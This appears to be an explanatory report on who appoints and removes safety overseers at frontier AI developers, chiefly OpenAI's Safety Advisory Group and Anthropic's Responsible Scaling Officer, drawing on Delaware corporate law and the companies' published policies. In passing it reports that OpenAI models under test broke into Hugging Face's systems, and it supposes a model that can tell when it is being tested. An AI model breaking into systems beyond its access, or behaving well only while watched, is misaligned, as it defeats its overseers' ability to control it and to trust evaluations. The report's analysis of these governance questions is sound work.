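# Who appoints and who can remove AI developers' safety oversight officers

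## Which safety posts are at issue, and what does power over them consist of?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. The larger ones have published frontier safety policies, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an autonomous system. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy since a 2024 summit in Seoul. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as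 a violation remains unclear.

In these policies, some developers also name people who take part in deciding whether to train or release a model. A safety oversight post is an office, or a seat in a group, with that role. Its holder will sometimes have to tell the chief executive that a model should wait, and the chief executive may have appointed them. How long the holder can keep disagreeing depends partly on who can appoint people to the post and who can remove them.

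Clearly described posts are rare. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies on whether they described a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Many policies also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only the policy documents, so a company with a low score may well employ a risk officer whom it has never described in public.

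### Four kinds of overseer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes "a designated member of staff", the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) review severe risks and recommend safeguards to the chief executive or their designee. OpenAI also has a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

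The remaining kind is an outside body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar role at OpenAI.

These arrangements are still changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave both the SAG and the SSC a role.

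The four kinds of post depend on the chief executive to different degrees. Staff officers and employees who sit on an advisory group normally work for management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to the chief executive. Directors do not work for management, and independent directors have no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Trustees are even further removed from the chief executive. Boards and trusts therefore matter both as overseers and because they may hold power over the jobs of the people inside the company.

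### The default chain of control in a US company

Anthropic, like most large US companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any of them, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove them only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. The LTBT holds a special class of Anthropic stock that carries this right.

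In an explanation of its structure, Anthropic says that its board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that the leadership team hires and manages the employees.

Employment law governs dismissal at the bottom of the chain. In almost every US state, employment is at will by default, so either side can end it at any time and the employer needs no reason. However, an employer may not dismiss someone for an unlawful reason, such as race or, under many statutes, reporting a breach of the law. A contract can also promise severance or restrict dismissal to stated causes. Without protection from a contract or whistleblower statute, an employee who judges a model too risky has no general right to keep the job.

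In 2015 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, rejected a majority stockholder's attempt to appoint officers directly. According to the case note *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015), stockholders must appoint or remove officers by choosing directors, because appointing officers is among the board's core functions. Specific authority in a statute or the charter could change this rule.

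The ruling seems to imply that an outside trust whose power is to elect directors could not, by default, reinstate a dismissed safety officer, though no court has applied it to an AI developer's safety officer. The trust could replace directors, and the new board could instruct the chief executive to rehire the officer or appoint a new chief executive who could do so, but by then the disputed model might have been on the market for months.

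### Corporate officer or employee with a title

A "safety officer" may legally be an officer of the corporation, appointed by the board, or may be an employee to whom management gave the title.

Under Section 142 of the Delaware law, a corporation's bylaws (its internal rules) or a board resolution sets its officers' titles and duties. The bylaws or the board also determine how the company chooses officers and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over, or until the officer resigns or is removed. The board fills a vacancy if the bylaws don't say how to fill it.

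Section 142 refers to the removal of officers but has no rule on who may remove them or on what grounds, whereas section 141 has explicit rules on both points for directors. For officers, the answer depends on the bylaws, which private companies rarely publish, or, if the bylaws don't cover it, on the board's general authority over the business.

So officer status probably protects a dissenter less than it sounds. The board is more likely to have been involved in appointing an officer, and more likely to ask questions if the post suddenly becomes vacant. But section 142 does not specify how officers must be chosen, so the bylaws can let the chief executive choose some of them. It also does not require anyone to give a reason for removing an officer.

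A designated employee has even less protection than a corporate officer, because Section 142 does not apply and employment is at will by default. Management can give the title to someone else without a board vote. Anthropic's phrase "a designated member of staff" fits an employee, although the board could separately have made the same person a corporate officer. The word "officer" in the title does not establish whether the person is one.

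### The rights that make up power over a post

Removal power is the right to end someone's time in a post, whether or not they stay employed. It is one of at least six rights over a post, which different people can hold. The table shows who likely holds each right where no special rule exists. The entries for appointment, term and abolition of a corporate office follow from section 142, and the others are based on the board's general authority and ordinary employment practice.

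| Right | Corporate officer in Delaware | Designated employee |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | As the bylaws prescribe or the board determines | Management |
| Set the term | As the bylaws prescribe or the board determines | Management; often there is no term |
| Renew | Whoever appoints; the old officer stays until a successor takes over | Management, if there is a term |
| Remove | As the bylaws provide, otherwise the board | Management, for any lawful reason |
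| Set pay and resources | The board, which can delegate this to the chief executive | Management |
| Abolish the post | Whoever can change the bylaws or board resolution behind it | Management |

A charter, the bylaws or an employment contract can change these defaults. A promise in a frontier safety policy may change them in practice, but it is uncertain whether the officer could enforce the promise.

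The power to appoint comes into play first and is the hardest to see in use. A chief executive who chooses a like-minded officer may never need to remove one, and outsiders will see that the two agree but not that the officer was selected for it. The effect of term lengths is more ambiguous. A fixed term can protect an officer until it ends, provided that nobody can cut it short, but a short term also gives the appointer frequent chances to let a critic go without explanation.

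An officer's pay and resources affect how well the officer can argue against a release. Objections need evidence, and gathering it takes evaluators, computing time and access to the model. An officer who loses these still has the right to object but has few means of persuading anyone. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for resourcing work under the Preparedness Framework.

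Abolishing an oversight body removes all its members at once, without having to fault any of them. Google did this with its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside ethics panel, which it shut down a week after announcing, following protests over some of the members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the council among the failures that designers of such bodies should learn from.

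A reorganisation can be harder to interpret from outside, because it may be unclear whether a safety unit still exists in the form outsiders knew. For example, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The disputed report is not evidence that OpenAI abolished anything.

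All six rights depend on the policy that creates the post, so whoever can rewrite that policy also has power over the post. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain the position of RSO. That promise holds only until the policy is changed, which requires the board's approval.

### How an officer can lose a post without a dismissal

Dismissal protection is a rule that limits how an officer can be removed, for example by requiring the board's consent, a stated cause or public disclosure. A narrow rule is easy to get around.

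Suppose a company's bylaws forbid the chief executive to dismiss the head of model safety without a board vote. The current head, Ines Varga, has a two-year term that ends in June. In March she refuses to approve a release. The chief executive could wait until June and appoint someone else. If June is too late, he could move release approvals to a new "launch council" and ask Varga to lead a research project at the same salary. Or he could leave her duties as they are and have her report to the head of product, who would then decide which of her warnings reach the board.

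He has not dismissed her in any of these versions, so the board never has to vote. To close the gaps, the company would have to give the board the decision on renewal, treat a loss of duties as a removal, and guarantee Varga's reporting line and her access to the directors. Each of these changes would also make it harder to replace an officer who is merely bad at the job.

Schuett and colleagues say that members of an ethics board may leave because their term expires, they resign or someone removes them, but they think nobody should be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. This principle is sensible but difficult to apply where the employer need not state its reasons.

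### The power to decide and the security to stay

Tenure is only half of an overseer's position. The other half is what the overseer can do about a model while in the post.

Advice is the weakest power, because the decision-maker may have to hear it but need not follow it. The SAG's recommendations are advice. An approval right is stronger, because the project cannot properly go ahead until the overseer agrees, so delay favours the overseer. Anthropic's RSO shares such approvals with the chief executive. Under a veto, the project goes ahead unless the overseer acts, so a veto is of little use to an overseer who learns of a release too late. OpenAI (2025) described the SSC as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", which is close to a veto, at least for a time.

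Decision power is fragile without tenure. If the chief executive can replace the holder of a veto at will, the veto binds only a chief executive who is unwilling to do so. It may still have some value, because dismissing a safety officer in the middle of a dispute can attract the attention of the board, the staff and the press, and a chief executive may prefer to delay the release. The veto is a weaker deterrent if the chief executive can replace the officer quietly or present the change as a reorganisation. The officer can also foresee the risk of dismissal, and may soften an objection long before anyone mentions that risk. Such self-restraint leaves no record, so it is hard to measure how often removal power matters.

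Overseers whose seats are secure can still lack power over a company's decisions. Axon, a maker of police equipment, had an ethics board on AI and policing for three years. Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Nothing in their account suggests that Axon had threatened anyone's seat. The members could have stayed, but the company had shown that it could act without them, and resigning was the strongest response available to them.

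An adviser who cannot lose a post over an opinion can still put an unwelcome view on record and repeat it at the next release. But that view can change a decision only if it reaches someone who can overrule management. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue that an ethics board would reduce risk more easily if it had a direct channel to the board of directors, and that it usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

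## Who chooses and replaces OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) gives this power to "OpenAI Leadership", its term for the chief executive or designee. That person also receives the SAG's recommendations.

Before OpenAI releases a model that the framework covers, the SAG reviews a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report gives the evidence on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help novices make known biological weapons. The Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones.

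The group also decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. These powers affect what OpenAI tests, but OpenAI Leadership still decides whether to release a model.

### Members, terms and the chair

Appendix B sets no minimum size for the group, lists no required expertise and reserves no seat for anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the SAG as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". Its members therefore presumably have other jobs at OpenAI, in which they also answer to the chief executive, directly or through a manager. The framework does not name them or commit OpenAI to announcing changes in membership.

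Members serve one-year terms, and OpenAI Leadership may reappoint them any number of times. The stated aim is to keep experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. Members have no right to renewal, and OpenAI Leadership does not have to explain why it chose someone else.

The chair has more power than the other members but a less secure position. Under Appendix B the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a divided group may recommend what the chair thinks. OpenAI Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate, but the appendix sets no separate term for it. As the appendix is written, a chief executive who disliked the group's advice could appoint a different chair and leave everyone else in place. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, but is not expressly required to record a minority view.

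Appendix B has no rule on whether OpenAI Leadership can remove a member before their term ends. A member could argue that a "one year" term means a full year, but the framework lists no grounds for removal and no procedure for contesting it. A SAG seat looks like an internal assignment, so whoever makes the assignment can presumably end it. Where employment is at will, OpenAI could also dismiss the member from the company. Both points are inferences from ordinary employment practice, and an unpublished charter for the group could set different rules.

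### What annual reappointment does to a dissenter

A chief executive will rarely need to remove a SAG member, because every seat comes up for renewal within a year. If a member argues against releasing a model, OpenAI Leadership can wait for her term to end, give the seat to a colleague, and cite the framework's goal of bringing in fresh perspectives. That may be the real reason, since rotation brings in new views and a long-serving member may have grown used to risks that a newcomer would question.

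A member who wants to stay therefore has a reason to object only in the worst cases. The more she values the seat, the stronger that reason is. She can lose the seat without losing her salary, and since OpenAI expects turnover, leaving the group carries little stigma. The greater pressure probably comes from her regular job, where management decides her pay, her promotion and whether she keeps the job.

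OpenAI Leadership also has less need to replace a dissenter because the SAG cannot block its decisions. Appendix B lets Leadership decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

The clause could be read narrowly, as only stopping the SAG from holding up a release by asking for another round of tests, or broadly, as letting OpenAI Leadership bypass the group whenever it likes. The explanation about filibustering supports the narrow reading, but the permission has no conditions, such as urgency or a requirement to notify the board. On either reading, a member who keeps objecting cannot delay a release, though they can embarrass the chief executive.

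### How a disagreement would proceed

Suppose the SAG finds that a new model's safeguards do too little to stop it from helping novices build a biological weapon, but the chief executive disagrees and wants to release the model. The table shows how this dispute would proceed under version 2 of the framework.

| Step | Does it happen automatically? |
|---|---|
| The SAG reviews the model's capabilities and safeguards | Yes, unless OpenAI Leadership acts without the group |
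| The SAG finds the safeguards insufficient | No. The members must reach this judgement, and the chair can settle it |
| The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership | Yes |
| OpenAI Leadership rejects it and approves the release | No. The chief executive or designee chooses |
| OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning | Yes |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learns of the dispute | Uncertain. The SSC has "visibility into processes", but no clause sends it every rejected recommendation |
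| The SSC reviews the decision or requires a report | No. The SSC must choose to |
| The board reverses the decision | No. The directors must choose to |
| Employees learn what the SAG recommended | No. An employee must ask |

The objection reaches the chief executive automatically, but directors can overturn the chief executive's decision only if they know about the dispute and choose to act. Appendix B does not require OpenAI to delay the release while they consider the decision, and it sets no deadline for a review. If the SSC first hears of the dispute after the release, the board can still order a change of course, but people may already have misused the model.

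It is also unclear whether the chief executive would be breaking the framework. In the framework, OpenAI commits to releasing a model with High capability, the lower of its two danger thresholds, only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. But OpenAI Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, so the chief executive could conclude that the safeguards were sufficient and claim to have kept the commitment. The framework has no separate test to show whether the SAG or the chief executive was right.

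The public might not learn of the dispute either. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it considers them necessary, but it does not expressly promise to disclose any SAG recommendation against the release.

### What the board received under the 2023 version

The SAG dates from December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version already let OpenAI Leadership appoint the members and the chair, included the yearly rotation and the filibuster clause, and allowed the board to reverse decisions. Its introduction described the SAG as helping the board as well as the company's leadership (OpenAI, 2023).

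The beta version said OpenAI Leadership would choose the SAG's members "in consultation with" the board, which OpenAI described as common practice for important roles. The chief executive could have listened to the directors and still appointed whomever he wanted. But the directors would have known who was joining, and could have asked why a known critic was leaving. Version 2 omits the sentence about consulting the board.

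OpenAI also changed how information reaches the board. In the beta version, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which carried out the risk evaluations, was to send a monthly report to the SAG, OpenAI Leadership and the board. When the SAG's chair forwarded a case to OpenAI Leadership, the chair was also to share it with the board. The directors were to get appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask".

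Version 2 drops the monthly report and the chair's duty to copy in the directors. The SSC can require reports "from OpenAI Leadership", so the directors may have to rely on information from the person whose decision they are reviewing. This is probably the more serious loss for an overruled SAG member, because under the beta version the group's objection would have reached the board without anyone having to bypass the chief executive.

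OpenAI did not draw attention to either change. Version 2's change log lists twelve key changes, and the one on governance, "Clarify the governance process", mentions neither the consultation nor the reports. OpenAI may have continued both practices without writing them down, and the SSC may see more than the text requires. In both of the beta version's example scenarios, OpenAI Leadership agrees with the SAG and the board has no reason to step in, so the beta version does not show how a dispute would be handled either.

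### The case against the chief executive's control, and the reply

Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee picks the advisers and decides whether to renew them and whether to follow their advice. The same person is responsible for resourcing the work behind that advice. Critics can fairly object that the framework guarantees a procedure but leaves the result to one person. A chief executive who wants to hear about risks will get a careful recommendation, but one who has already decided to release a model can reject it, and the only internal check is a board that may not know of the rejection.

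One reply is that somebody has to decide, and OpenAI is at least clear about who does. Stelling and colleagues found that many other developers' policies leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. If a release that the SAG opposed caused serious harm, OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody in particular had accepted the risk. Giving the SAG a veto would also probably change little while the chief executive still chose its members.

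A better reply is that OpenAI's employees can request and receive a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards. Any employee can also report a suspected violation of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns. A chief executive who overrules the SAG must therefore expect that colleagues may find out, and some of them will have the expertise to judge whether the SAG was right. OpenAI Leadership can decline to reappoint a member, but the recommendation that member helped write stays on record, and employees can still request a summary of it.

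This safeguard is limited because an employee has to suspect a dispute before asking about it. OpenAI also sets no deadline for answering, so the summary may arrive after the release. It can withhold highly sensitive information, and disputes over biological or cyber risks are likely to involve much of it. The beta version went further by making reports and decisions visible within OpenAI, with redactions, whether or not anyone asked. Staff access makes it harder to overrule the SAG quietly, but it does not protect the SAG's members from removal, and the employees who ask about disputes also work for the chief executive.

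### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European AI rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy has no rules on appointing or removing SAG members, and it refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

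The new policy gives more people a formal role in changing the rules, but only the rules in the policy itself. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may each propose updates. OpenAI's legal function oversees the process and determines which updates the policy needs, but the policy does not specify who gives final approval.

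Material updates then go "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Directors receive these policy changes without having to ask, but OpenAI's duty to inform them does not extend to a rejected SAG recommendation or a change in the SAG's membership.

The Irish company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes". The policy gives them no say over who sits on the SAG. It does not specify whether they could keep a model off the European market, though as directors they may have that power under company law. But a parent company normally chooses its subsidiaries' directors, so their independence from OpenAI's management would depend on who they are. The policy does not require any of them to be independent.

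### Who appoints the heads of safety and preparedness?

Neither the Frontier Governance Framework nor either version of the Preparedness Framework has a rule on who appoints or dismisses the Head of Safety Systems or the Head of Preparedness. Version 2 refers only to a "safety organization leader", who works with the SAG to carry out the framework. Management fills posts like these by default, so the chief executive probably chooses or approves their holders.

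It isn't clear who holds the posts of Head of Safety Systems and Head of Preparedness. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report that relays the *Financial Times*, identifies Dylan Scandinaro as the leader of the Preparedness team and says he has moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team, told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its "head of safety". That title may be a shorter name for Head of Safety Systems. It is uncertain whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness.

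Version 2 makes such a reorganisation easier because it assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name. Management can move the team's people and tasks without amending the framework or consulting the SAG. The beta version gave the team specific duties, including the monthly report, so dissolving the team would have breached OpenAI's own policy unless someone else took over the work.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

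OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may soon change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was changing its safety practices partly because OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger thresholds. In version 2, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

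The changes OpenAI described in August were mostly technical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* lists closer monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for studying how models reason, but no new way of appointing the SAG.

By mid-November 2026 there was no clear sign that OpenAI had published the new framework. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as a mix of "scalable" automated tests and deeper expert assessments, which matches version 2. This is weak evidence, since the newspaper could have been working from an old copy.

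Two days later, OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under version 2, the SAG reviews every release the framework covers, so "may" could mean review is becoming optional. It could also be loose wording, because the post also covers training and internal use, and version 2 does not require the SAG to review every model at those stages.

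Version 2 sets out how OpenAI can replace it with a new framework. The SAG reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation, OpenAI Leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. If OpenAI follows that procedure, the chief executive or a designee will decide whether the new framework limits the chief executive's power to choose and replace the SAG's members.

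## Who chooses and replaces Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule on who appoints or can remove the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). By default, a company's management decides which employee holds a designated role, so the chief executive can probably choose and replace the RSO unless the board has reserved that decision for itself.

The policy does commit Anthropic to keeping the post. Section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version, gives the RSO six duties:

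- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

The RSO has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises on releases. The RSO has no fixed term, so Anthropic's chief executive cannot quietly drop a critic at a yearly renewal, but the RSO is not guaranteed any period in the post either.

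The policy does not define which decisions are "relevant" enough to need the RSO's approval. The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so an assertive RSO could read the word broadly. However, the policy does not expressly require the chief executive to accept that reading.

### The post is better protected than the person

Anthropic would have to change the RSP to abolish the post. The table compares the rules for changing the post with the rules for replacing the person who holds it.

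| Step | Rule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the post or change its listed duties | The chief executive and the RSO propose the change; the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
| Announce such a change | Anthropic publishes the new version by the date it takes effect and records the differences |
| Choose a new RSO | None |
| Remove the RSO | None |
| Fill a vacancy | Anthropic promises to maintain the position but sets no deadline |
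| Announce a new RSO | None |

Read literally, the rule on policy changes requires the chief executive and the RSO to propose changes together, so an RSO could refuse to propose abolishing the post. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, a more cooperative successor could agree to propose it. The board could probably also abolish the post without a proposal, under its general authority over the company.

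*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the policy rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That fairly describes how little the policy binds the company as a whole, but Anthropic would have to abolish the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in public and with the directors' approval. The RSP would let it replace the RSO without telling anyone outside the company.

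### Where else Anthropic could have a rule

Anthropic could have a rule on the RSO's tenure outside the RSP, which doesn't include one. Anthropic (2026) released a Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy internally in February and posted it publicly in March. By Anthropic's description, the February update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements such as California's. Neither document is an obvious place for a rule on who appoints the RSO, but either could contain one, as could the company's bylaws or the RSO's employment contract.

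The RSP offers the RSO one indirect protection. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches of the policy, and the RSO is a member of staff. If the chief executive released a model without an approval the policy requires, the RSO could report it, and dismissing the RSO for doing so would break that promise.

An RSO who refuses to approve a release but doesn't accuse anyone of a breach is in a weaker position, because the promise probably doesn't cover a judgement about risk. The RSO could try to report the disagreement as a breach, but would then need to identify a rule that the chief executive had broken.

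### A disagreement over a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's experts write a draft, and the company collects comments from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. They also decide on any resulting development or deployment plans.

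The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive could disagree over a report on a model that carries out much of Anthropic's own research. The experts might conclude that the model is very unlikely to sabotage that work, and the chief executive, satisfied with the tests, might want to go ahead. But the RSO might refuse to approve the report, believing that the model could tell when it was being tested and that its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence.

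Section 3.4 of the RSP, which sets out this procedure, has no tie-breaker. It most naturally means that the chief executive and the RSO must both approve, so the RSO's refusal blocks the report and the plans that depend on it. But the text doesn't exclude a shared decision in which the chief executive, as the more senior of the two, has the last word.

The board might not learn of the deadlock. The chief executive and the RSO must send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT, but only after they have approved the report, so this duty does not apply while they disagree. The directors would probably notice if the report was late, and Anthropic must regularly brief the LTBT on developments related to Risk Reports. The RSO could also contact a director, which the policy neither provides for nor forbids.

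The chief executive could agree to more tests, or the RSO could give way. If neither happens, the chief executive could make a colleague RSO who is willing to approve the report. Anthropic would then have followed its procedure, because the chief executive and the RSO would both have approved the report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might find nothing wrong.

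The directors and trustees would receive the approved report, but the policy doesn't expressly entitle them to an account of the first RSO's refusal. Internal comments on the draft must go to them with the approved report, so an RSO who foresees a dispute would do well to object in writing while Anthropic is still collecting those comments.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model, so many releases will also fall between two reports. It must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not expressly require the chief executive and the RSO to approve that analysis. For such a release, the RSO would have to rely on the general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions.

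The RSO can force one step without the chief executive's agreement: an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. The review is mandatory if the report covers a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version leaves out information an outside expert would need to judge the risk. The RSO alone can decide that the second condition is met, as can the chief executive, the board or the LTBT. The reviewers publish their findings, which could embarrass a chief executive who had ignored a serious objection. But the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model until they finish.

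### When the board and the trust must approve

The chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports, but the board and the LTBT must also give explicit approval if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This analysis argues that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

In these cases, the chief executive gains less from replacing the RSO. A new RSO could approve the report, but the chief executive would still have to persuade the directors and the financially disinterested trustees. An RSO with doubts about the report would also know that its recipients could reject it.

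It is less clear who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies even partly on other developers' risks, it must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards in the report, but it needs the extra approvals only if the argument plays a major role. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote could present the decision as resting mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards. The RSO could dispute this as a question of how to interpret the policy, but the two would again have no tie-breaker.

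### Complaints about the RSO and reports to the board

Staff can report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously or under their own names. They can choose from several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

This rule lets employees complain about the RSO to someone other than the RSO. It does little to protect the RSO, and the board member who receives the complaint need not be independent of management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists chief executive Dario Amodei as a director and president Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. Under the rule as written, either of them could receive a complaint about the RSO.

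The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. If an employee reported that the chief executive had released a model without the RSO's approval, the report could go to the RSO, who might already know, or to another executive, who might well answer to the chief executive.

Anthropic promises to update the directors every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, whether or not an investigation confirms them, and to notify them promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But the company as a whole makes this promise, and the RSO's six listed duties do not include notifying the board. An RSO with a personal duty to notify the directors could go to them without appearing disloyal to the chief executive. Under version 3.4, the RSO can probably still go to them, but it would look more like a personal decision to escalate.

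### How the rules have changed since 2023

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in version 1.0 of the policy, published in September 2023, to appointing an RSO, and kept the commitment through version 2.2. Version 2.0, from October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties and added internal criticism and outside expert input to the company's risk assessments. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve evaluations in advance, because the best tests were changing too often. According to the changelog, versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed only the capability thresholds and security standards, so version 2.2 presumably kept version 2.0's governance rules.

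Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, changed what an RSO could base an objection on, although Anthropic describes the new governance commitments as similar in purpose to the old ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. An RSO could therefore have objected that a required safeguard was missing, and might have been able to prove it.

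Under the current version, Anthropic instead explains why it believes that a model's benefits justify its risks. It keeps some firmer commitments, such as delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In most other cases, the RSO would have to argue that the chief executive had weighed the risks and benefits wrongly. The chief executive can reject that argument without obviously breaking the policy, so the RSO's influence depends more than before on the ability to stay in the post and keep refusing.

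The LTBT gained more power in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports. All staff with regular clearance could previously read them, but the company now promises only to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That is plausible, but the change also means that fewer colleagues can check whether an RSO's objection was sound.

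The changelog, which goes back to 2023, has no entry about how Anthropic appoints or removes the RSO.

### The two known holders

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its chief technology officer, was the RSO until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over. Anthropic announced the handover and version 2.0 of the policy in the same post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). News sites also reported the handover, including Silicon Republic in *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*.

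The announcement, which survives in a forum copy as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said that Kaplan "will serve" as RSO, "succeeding" McCandlish. This wording does not specify whether the chief executive, the board or the founders together had chosen him.

McCandlish stayed at Anthropic after the handover, and in November 2026 The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) gave his title as chief architect. The title of RSO can therefore pass from one executive to another without anyone leaving the company. Nothing in the announcement's wording suggests that McCandlish had fallen out with management, and a handover after the policy's first year is unremarkable.

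It is uncertain whether Kaplan is still the RSO. Mowshowitz, writing about version 3.0, counted the "CSO" among those who could veto major advances. "CSO" probably stands for chief science officer, and the policy gives that power to the RSO, so Mowshowitz seems to have assumed that Kaplan held both posts. This is weak evidence that he still does, and it predates the current version of the policy.

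### Does it help to have a co-founder in the post?

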